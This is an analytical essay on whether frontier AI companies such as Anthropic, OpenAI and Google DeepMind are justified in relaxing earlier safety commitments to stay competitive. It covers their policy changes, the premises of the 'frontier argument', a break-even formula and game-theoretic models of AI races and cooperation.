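# Does staying at the AI frontier justify relaxing earlier safety commitments?

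## The companies, their promises and what counts as relaxing one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and the frontier is the small group of companies that build such models. People worried about the dangers of AI founded or lead several of these companies, which have made safety commitments. A safety commitment is a public promise to do something, or refrain from it, in order to reduce risk from AI.

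The companies have since loosened many of their commitments. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison that the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to stated danger thresholds. Some cited competitors' behaviour. Anthropic in particular has defended the change on safety grounds, using what is known here as the frontier argument. It argues that a careful company loses its power to make AI safer if it falls behind its rivals, so it should loosen a promise that would make it fall behind.

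### The frontier and three of its companies

Computing power is the main reason the group stays small. When OpenAI started in 2015, its backers pledged $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Less than four years later, OpenAI (2019) had concluded that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Hardware also attracts researchers, because many experiments make sense only on large models. Their work produces better models, which bring in the customers and investors who pay for more hardware. OpenAI has made a similar point about safety research, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

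OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free of any need to make money, and warned of the damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy that day in which OpenAI hoped to spread AI as broadly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the statement's wording year by year and found that the 2024 text no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected that change with the company's restructuring as a for-profit business.

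Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president of safety and policy, founded the company, and at least nine OpenAI colleagues joined them, AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said it would spend the $124 million it had raised on computationally intensive research into large systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Its valuation had reached $800 billion by April 2026, according to Desmarais (2026) in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq that November.

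Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose machine intelligence. Google bought it in 2014, and press reports at the time said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the combined unit would build more capable systems more safely and responsibly. Because Google DeepMind is a division of Google, some of the promises that apply to its work are Google's own.

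### Four kinds of promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, in September 2023. OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one. Most of these policies mix promises of very different strength, and it helps to sort the promises by the conditions the company attaches to them.

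An unconditional promise holds regardless of what happens outside the company. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose and what it has done about them. The report is due whatever Anthropic's rivals do, and anyone can check whether it was published on time.

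Under an if-then commitment, a model that reaches a stated capability must have stated safeguards in place before work continues. The RSP began on this principle, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0. A model able to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, would call for stricter protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when the company's progress outruns its safety procedures. The weak point of such a promise is that it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached the stated capability. Anthropic says that its models have come close to some thresholds while its tests could not establish whether they had crossed them.

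A competitor-contingent commitment depends on what other companies do. In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic says it will delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the obligation lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Anthropic judges all of this itself, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in this situation.

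Adding one clause can make an if-then commitment depend on what competitors do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises that a model with "High" capability, enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, will have adequate safeguards before release. But it says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

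Lastly, a company may set a public goal, which means it announces a target and reports on its progress but breaks no promise if it misses. Anthropic lists its goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments". They can still be exact. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record it as complete on 6 October 2026. A goal may therefore produce more work than a badly drafted promise would, but if the research had failed, the goal would not have required Anthropic to hold back a model.

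### What counts as a relaxation

A relaxation is a change that removes a commitment, narrows it, makes it conditional or turns it into a goal. Companies often revise their policies in ways that do none of these things. The term is not a criticism, since a relaxation may be wise.

Some changes only clarify wording. After version 3.0 was published, readers pointed out that "doubling the pace of AI progress" could mean doubling either the progress of AI itself or only the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) chose the first meaning in version 3.1, as recorded on its page of dated RSP changes. A sceptic could reply that this threshold is probably harder for a model to reach, so the obligations attached to it would apply later. But if Anthropic meant this all along, the promise has not changed.

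Correcting a mistaken rule can be hard to distinguish from loosening it. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between its comprehensive model evaluations from three months to six. It had just missed a deadline by three days, and it said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. The change weakened the written commitment, but whether it reduced safety depends on whether careful tests every six months catch the problems that rushed tests every three months would have caught. That becomes less likely the faster models improve.

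To see whether a change needs the frontier argument to justify it, it helps to ask whether the company would have made the same change without competitors. A company can defend fixing a test that measures the wrong thing without mentioning competitors, because the test would be bad even for a monopolist. Relaxing a promise to halt is different, because a company that halts loses its place only if others keep going. The check is imperfect, since competition is also why the testing teams were in a hurry.

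Replacing one safeguard with another is not a relaxation either, provided the new one does the same job equally well. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and added Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, for the research organisation GovAI, came round to a fairly favourable view of the policy overall. They also noted that if Anthropic published a report finding the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, it would not face the reaction that breaking a pause promise would have brought. The change is a relaxation by the definition used here, even for someone who thinks the new policy is better overall, because a report that describes a model after the decision does not do the job of a pause, which keeps the model from being trained or released.

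A company's own label for a change doesn't settle whether it relaxes a commitment. Anthropic called version 2.2, of May 2025, "a minor revision", but it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft, from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand (ASL, for AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's name for a graded set of safeguards). This narrowed the commitment in the same month that Anthropic first put the standard into force.

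The most awkward case to classify is a promise that a company has stopped repeating but has not formally withdrawn. One example is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which committed the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI later cited that clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as protection against bad incentives. Desmarais reported that OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles contains no mention of stepping aside, and concluded that the company would no longer do so. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

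### What holds a company to its word

A company that writes its own safety policy also interprets it and can rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing the board. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the leadership decides. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although people had easily got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". He held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

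One harm from going back on a promise is to the company's reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded all such promises by AI companies as worthless. If that view spreads, the next promise will reassure fewer people, including those Anthropic hopes to persuade to make promises of their own.

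Staff are the other source of pressure, and perhaps the stronger one, since skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes recruits choosing Anthropic for its responsible practices. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. People disagree about how much these pressures achieve. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments consistently give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

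A law can stop a company from relaxing a commitment on its own. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and these rules drew on the companies' voluntary policies. However, a duty to have a framework is much weaker than a duty to pause, and Anthropic meets its legal obligations mainly through a separate document, so most of the RSP remains voluntary. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies, arguing in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the race might never have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law.

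### The question, and the changes it concerns

When a company says that it must loosen a promise to stay influential, outsiders will find the claim hard to check because it depends on a comparison with a world nobody can observe, in which the company kept its word and fell behind. Amodei makes a comparison of this kind when he writes that Anthropic's approach could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

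The company also usually benefits from loosening a burdensome promise, so a company that cared nothing for safety would be tempted to do the same and could give the same explanation. Outsiders therefore have to look for evidence the company does not control, especially what rivals and governments did afterwards. These are the main changes to examine.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI | Moves most of its staff from the non-profit into a company that can pay investors a capped return |
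| 2024 | OpenAI | Drops safety from its mission statement, by Willison's comparison |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Widens the clause under which it may lower safeguards if a rival lacks them, as Williams and Freund note |
| February 2025 | Google | Removes from its AI Principles the list of uses, weapons among them, that it would not pursue |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to adjust safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
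| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security must withstand |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the implied promise to pause and turns its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Omits the promise to assist a safety-minded rival from its new principles, as Desmarais reported |
| By July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Weakens its pledge to pause, in the judgment of the Future of Life Institute |

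## The argument and its premises

OpenAI published an early form of the frontier argument in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with the effects of artificial general intelligence, because arguing for good policy and safety would not be enough. It did not explain why arguing would be insufficient. In the same document, it promised to assist a safety-minded rival, which meant that it could imagine giving up its place at the front. OpenAI has continued to use the sentence about the cutting edge, quoting it to describe its mission in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general that defended its restructuring (OpenAI, 2025).

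Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the reasons missing from the Charter. The company argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers would struggle to make progress on them without such systems. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how well a method works as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of it.

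Anthropic recognized that this kind of safety research might speed up dangerous technology, but it also worried that "excessive caution" would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on models far behind the frontier. In the same essay it announced that it would soon make if-then commitments, and six months later it published the RSP. So in 2023 Anthropic expected both to keep such commitments and to stay near the frontier. The argument for relaxing commitments starts when a company decides that it can't do both.

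Similar reasoning appears in a leaked memo about fundraising. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that on 20 July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the Middle East held $100 billion or more in capital, and that without it "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He accepted that the money would enrich "dictators", but thought it was difficult to run a business on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success. The memo concerned investors, not a promise about AI risk, so acting on it would not be a relaxation in the sense used here. But the reasoning follows the same steps: a principle costs the company money, having less money makes it harder to keep up, and so the company compromises on the principle.

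### How far ahead a company has to be

Amodei restated the argument in October 2026, in reply to a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic posted by Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. In the reply, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he described the race to the top as the company's long-held strategy, in which Anthropic can raise the bar for the whole industry by showing how to build AI responsibly. He wrote that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and said he had learned this repeatedly. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, paraphrased him as saying that the strategy only works at the frontier. That is a stronger claim than the one he made, and he said in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works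 to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He also described a "real tension" between the extra influence a leader has and the acceleration it causes.

Calvin's list includes a much blunter version. According to Calvin, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments published on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Calvin did not name the speaker. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters on the day the accord was published that it was only "a start", but does not include the line about second place. Amodei's reply to Calvin is the best evidence that someone did say it for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary,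 Amodei agreed that the last three items on the list, including this one, could have been handled better, and he took responsibility for them.

In 2023 Anthropic wanted to avoid falling far behind, which a company could do from third or fourth place. The remark about second place is a stronger claim and, taken literally, would justify loosening a promise whenever a rival was about to pull slightly ahead. If influence fades gradually as a company slips, as Amodei's footnote implies, then a company that loses a few months loses a little influence, and preventing that could justify only a small concession on safety.

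### Five premises

Most of these statements defend being at the frontier. Someone could agree with all of them and still think that a company should keep its promises once it is there. Anthropic applied the reasoning to its own promises in version 3.0 of the RSP, but the full argument for a relaxation, with the steps that usually go unstated, looks like this:

1. Keeping the commitment would cost the company its place at the frontier.
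2. That place gives the company safety influence that it could not get elsewhere.
3. The company will use this influence for safety.
4. The influence reduces risk by more than the relaxation adds through weaker safeguards, a faster race and lost credibility.
5. The company has no cheaper way to keep the influence.

Therefore the company should relax the commitment.

Premise 1 is that keeping the promise would lose the company its position at the frontier, or at least make that much more likely. This is easily confused with the weaker claim that the promise would lose it revenue or a few weeks, which a company can usually survive. Anthropic's own record makes the premise harder to establish. In November Amodei wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Anthropic is still at the frontier, so such sacrifices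 evidently don't always lose a company its position. A defender can reply that Anthropic kept the promises that allowed it to stay at the frontier and relaxed the ones that didn't. That may be true, but then the company has to explain why this particular promise belongs in the second group.

Premise 3 is partly about motives, and even a sincere company could get it wrong. A company can use its influence over a law to weaken it. The last item on Calvin's list, for example, is a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Max Tegmark, who blames the companies for the lack of binding rules, told Axios that all of them "succumb to the incentives". Staying at the frontier also strengthens these incentives. A company that raises tens of billions of dollars to keep up takes on investors who expect a return, and its leaders will make later decisions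 under that pressure. The people who relax a promise today are therefore predicting how they will act in a company that may have changed a good deal by then.

On premise 5, a company usually has more options than relaxing a commitment or keeping it and losing. It could suspend a rule for a single model and restore it on a fixed date, lobby for a law that binds its rivals to the same rule, or help people outside the frontier companies do the work that seems to require a frontier company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to a version of the last option by offering employee-like access to "embedded evaluators", teams from outside organisations who can check its safety practices and help assess how it trains its models. But Amodei notes that some of the agreements that would do most to slow the industry are legally difficult and will need government support, and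 a company can't count on a law passing before its next release. Still, a company that relies on the frontier argument should be able to say which alternatives it tried.

### Six routes to influence

People who say that being at the frontier gives a company influence can mean at least six things: research on the best models, the example it sets, its appeal to talented people, pressure from customers, a say in lawmaking, and a lead it can later use to work on safety. These depend on being at the frontier to different degrees, and relaxing safety commitments damages some of them much more than others.

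The research case is the most developed. In a footnote to its 2023 essay, Anthropic explained that querying somebody else's model is not enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model, retrain it or study how it learns from rewards need to develop it themselves. That is a good reason to have large models but a weaker reason to have the largest, since a model a few months old presents most of the same problems. It is also not always a reason to sell them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first prioritized using it for safety research over releasing it, although few companies could pay for many models without releasing them.

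In September 2026 Amodei said that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment risks of the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He was arguing for the whole industry to slow down, but his observation also weakens the research case for any one company to keep up, because researchers can wait longer for the next model if they have years of work to do on the ones they already have.

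Amodei usually uses "the race to the top" to mean that a company influences its rivals by example. Rivals can adopt a safety technique once a company publishes it. More broadly, if a careful company prospers, the managers of other companies can no longer say that care is unaffordable. This depends on the company's success, since others learn little from the good habits of a failing company. But a company can set an example only of what it still does. If it drops a promise to pause so that it can stay at the frontier, it may still show rivals that testing and filtering are compatible with commercial success, but it will also have shown them that pausing is incompatible with it.

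The talent route has the most specific mechanism. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that when someone joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This plausibly works better for a company at the frontier, because researchers want to work on the best models and the strongest candidates have offers from several leading companies. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. The mechanism also works only for practices that Anthropic keeps.

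Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. A bank that has bought a well-secured model from one company may ask the next supplier for the same security. Customers can also have the opposite effect. According to Constantin, Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against it. Buyers have much more reason to pay for their own protection than for everyone else's, so customer pressure probably favours security and reliability over safeguards against catastrophe.

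OpenAI was referring to a voice in lawmaking when it wrote that advocacy alone would not be enough. The signing of the White House accord partly supports the idea, since the president invited the companies that build AI to take part, and a company that sells AI and asks for rules is harder to dismiss than an outside critic. However, one of the six signatories was Nvidia, which was included because it makes the chips. Being large and hard to replace may therefore matter more than having the best model in a given month. If so, a company could fall somewhat behind on capability and still be invited.

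The sixth route is to build up a lead and use it for safety later. A company that is six months ahead can pause for five months to test and repair a model and still be first. This route, unlike the others, requires being first, because a company that is level with its rivals has no time to spare. Anthropic has made a comparable argument about countries, writing that a large American lead by 2028 would help its efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. But a lead does nothing for safety until the company uses it, and a company that holds off now because rivals are close behind will often have just as good a reason to hold off next year. Amodei says that Anthropic used part of a lead in 2026 by holding back the general release of its Mythos models. A company that wanted others to rely on this route could commit in advance to the conditions under which it would use its lead this way.

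### The break-even condition

Premise 4 compares a gain with a cost, and it is clearer when written that way. Relaxing a promise does not buy influence outright. It buys a better chance of staying at the frontier, where the influence is. Call that improvement Δp: if the company has a 40% chance of staying when it keeps the promise and a 70% chance when it relaxes it, Δp is 0.3. Let b be the difference the company's position makes to the overall risk of catastrophe, meaning the risk if it has fallen behind minus the risk if it is at the frontier. On the other side are three added risks: d from the company's weaker safeguards, a from the acceleration that the relaxation causes, for instance when an earlier release prompts rivals to hurry, and c from lost credibility. The company should relax the promise only if

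Δp × b > d + a + c

Suppose, for illustration, that having this company at the frontier lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, from 10% to 8%, and that the three harms from relaxing its promise add 0.7 points. If relaxing the promise raises the company's chance of staying at the frontier by 0.3, the expected benefit is 0.6 points, so overall risk rises by 0.1 points. If it raises the chance by 0.5, the expected benefit is 1 point, and overall risk falls by 0.3 points. The break-even value of Δp is 0.7 divided by 2, or 0.35.

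The condition is harder to meet than it may look, because Δp can't be larger than the chance that the company would fall behind if it kept its commitment. With these numbers, a company can't justify the relaxation if it has more than a 65% chance of staying at the frontier without it, or if it will probably drop out whatever it does. The argument is strongest for a company between these extremes, whose place at the frontier depends on whether it relaxes the commitment. It therefore fits market leaders poorly, because they often have the least need to relax their commitments, even though they have the most influence to protect.

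Both of the concessions in Amodei's November essay make b smaller. If a company that has fallen behind keeps half of its influence, then being at the frontier is worth only 1 point instead of 2, and the break-even value of Δp doubles to 0.7. If instead the company keeps none of its influence when it falls behind, but its presence at the front adds 0.6 points of risk by speeding up everyone else, b comes to 1.4 and the break-even value is 0.5. (This is separate from a, which covers only the acceleration caused by the relaxation itself.)

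Defenders of the frontier argument can reply that 2 points is far too low. If AI is as dangerous as many of the people building it believe, and if one careful company could decide whether governments act, b might be 10 points. Then a Δp of only 0.07 would justify the same relaxation, and almost any real threat to the company's position would be enough. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it explains how people who are very worried about AI can reach a conclusion that looks reckless from outside. But if AI is that dangerous, weak safeguards at a leading company and a faster race are more dangerous too, so the harm from relaxing commitments can't stay at 0.7 points while b grows.

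A company can also pass the test every time and still do harm over several years. Suppose it relaxes three promises, and each relaxation has a Δp of 0.4 and adds 0.7 points of risk. Each decision looks sound, because the benefit is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points, which exceeds 0.7. Together, though, the three add 2.1 points of risk, more than the 2 points that a place at the frontier is worth even if the company is certain to keep it. Anyone judging whether relaxations have been worthwhile should therefore add them up, including the small ones that a company calls minor revisions.

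Premise 5 is needed because passing the test doesn't justify a relaxation if another option is better. Suppose staying at the frontier is worth 2 points. Scrapping a promise might raise the company's chance of staying by 0.5 but lose 0.7 points, for a net gain of 0.3. Suspending the promise for one model might raise the chance by only 0.4 but lose only 0.3 points, for a net gain of 0.5. Both pass, but the company should choose the suspension.

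Nobody can measure any of these quantities well, and the company estimating them would like to relax the promise. Because Δp and b are multiplied, moderately overestimating both greatly inflates the expected gain. A company that puts them at 0.5 and 3 when the true values are 0.3 and 2 will expect a gain of 1.5 points and get 0.6. The formula is mainly useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who disagree about a relaxation may agree about the harm from weaker safeguards and disagree only about whether the company would have fallen behind otherwise.

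### When restraint looks pointless

Companies also defend relaxations with a simpler argument that is easy to confuse with this one. Coinlive reported that when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that one company's commitment to halt training is meaningless if its competitors continue. This argument does not depend on the company having influenced anyone or planning to. In the formula, it amounts to claiming that d is close to zero, because rivals will build equally dangerous models whatever this company does.

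If that is right, the promise achieves nothing, which is a reason to drop it. But it doesn't follow that the world becomes safer when the company goes ahead. That requires the company to do some good at the frontier, so the argument still needs the influence premises. *Two Anthropics*, a blog essay on the company's founding ideas, separates the claim that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful companies are at the frontier from the claim that competing on safety will lead rivals to raise their standards. In the essay's reconstruction, the first claim is supposed to establish that careful companies have to be at the frontier. It can't do so alone, since powerful AI could be inevitable and an extra company at the frontier could still make it more dangerous.

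The simpler argument also assumes that one more risky model makes little difference. That is reasonable for some dangers. If a freely available model already gives useful help to someone making a weapon, a second one adds little. The assumption is doubtful for other dangers, because each company that trains a powerful model with weak safeguards creates a separate chance that the model escapes the company's control or is stolen. Amodei's claim in September that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" is another version of the argument, in which it matters who would build the technology instead.

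A company that uses both arguments needs to explain why rivals that would ignore it if it stopped would copy it when it tests carefully or publishes its risks. The most natural answer is that halting would end a rival's business, while better testing costs comparatively little. That position is consistent and may well be true. But it means that the race to the top spreads mostly the cheaper practices, so a company that gives up an expensive safeguard to stay in the race can count only the value of the cheaper ones in b.

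## What models of races and promises predict

Anyone who uses the frontier argument is predicting how rivals would behave if a company held back. Economists and philosophers have modeled such situations. Most of the models are very simple, and none can settle what a particular company should do, but they make it easier to see which assumptions the argument depends on.

### A race in which care costs speed

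*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

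A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind which of them succeeds, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

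Suppose that two teams are racing, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.01 × s on average. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the reduction adds a 0.01 chance of disaster, so it loses 0.005 on average. Each team therefore benefits from lowering its safety whenever s is above 0.5, and both end up at 0.5. Half of these races end in disaster, although both teams would do twice as well if both took full precautions.

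With n teams the same reasoning gives s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Together they give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
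| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With five, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by causing a disaster and cuts its precautions further. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin matters. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes precautions of just 0.1, so it causes a disaster nine times in ten. This supports the idea that a long lead gives a company room for safety, but it also implies that a company barely in front has almost none.

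### What happens when one team refuses to cut

Armstrong and colleagues describe a race in which each team repeatedly lowers its precautions a little in response to the others, without ever deciding to be reckless. In the two-team case with no information, if both teams start at full safety and take turns choosing their best reply, then under the paper's assumptions they choose safety levels of 0.82, 0.70, 0.62, 0.57 and so on down towards 0.5.

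The ratchet continues only if both teams keep cutting safety, however. The paper only works out cases in which all teams follow the same strategy, but its assumptions also determine what happens if one team holds its safety at 1 and its rival knows it will. The rival cuts its own safety to 0.82 and stops, because it already wins two-thirds of the time at that level and has more to lose from a disaster than it could gain from another cut. The risk of disaster is 12% instead of 50%, and the team that kept its safety at 1 still wins a third of the time.

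Suppose instead that the rival sets its safety at 0.2 and will not change it. If the first team keeps full precautions, it wins only 2% of the time and the risk of disaster is 78%. If it cuts its own safety to 0.53, it wins 22% of the time and the risk falls to 73%. The frontier argument holds in this case, since a careful team makes the world slightly safer by becoming less safe itself. But this depends on the rival's behaviour being fixed, and the same cut does harm if the rival responds to restraint.

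### How much rivals respond

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in the 2013 model, adding firms makes the race more dangerous, and when there are enough firms, they race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. According to a University of Chicago article about the research, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

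Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a weaker response. In the paper's model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Any company's research can cause a catastrophe that ruins all three, but each counts only its own third of the loss and hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. With illustrative numbers, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger of catastrophe, by 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule binding all three, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough. The risk of catastrophe is 75% when the companies race and 6% under the common rule.

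If one company alone slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on this research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of this improvement comes from nearly stopping one of the three dangerous projects. The risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not slowed at all. In this model, rivals may respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down or speeding up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving company keeps.

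The two models differ so much partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, while Gan assumes that any company can. Gan's assumption seems closer to the present situation, in which several companies train and use powerful models at once. Under that assumption, one company's restraint helps less than it does in the two-team race, but it is hard to call it pointless. A fall from 75% to 57% would be a large gain if the numbers were roughly right, but they come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured them.

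In Gan's model, if a leading company makes safety research more productive for everyone, its rivals feel safe enough to go faster. In the cases Gan calculated, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. So if a company counts the safety techniques it has given its rivals as influence gained by staying at the frontier, it should probably give them less weight.

A little evidence comes from people as well as mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simple race game reacted to their opponents' previous choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game is very different from a company with a board and lawyers. But if companies behave similarly, one that pulls ahead to set a good example puts its rivals in the position where they are least likely to follow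 it.

### When careful development is a problem of cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies may face a problem of trust instead of an unavoidable race. In their model, two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. Each company's best choice depends on the payoffs and on how likely it thinks the other is to be responsible.

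For example, suppose that each of two companies gets 10 if both are careful, 4 if neither is, and 0 if it alone is careful. If a company gets 12 by being careless while the other is careful, it does better by being careless whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If it gets only 8, it does better by being careful when it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In a stag hunt, relaxing a safety commitment can do harm even if it makes no model more dangerous, because if it lowers a rival's confidence that the company will be careful from 70% to 60%, the rival's best choice changes from careful to careless.

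According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot from all being careful and fear the results of all being careless. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by exploiting a careful rival. A conditional pause, for instance, limits what a company loses if nobody joins it. Askell and colleagues also cite OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-minded rival as a way to make racing less attractive.

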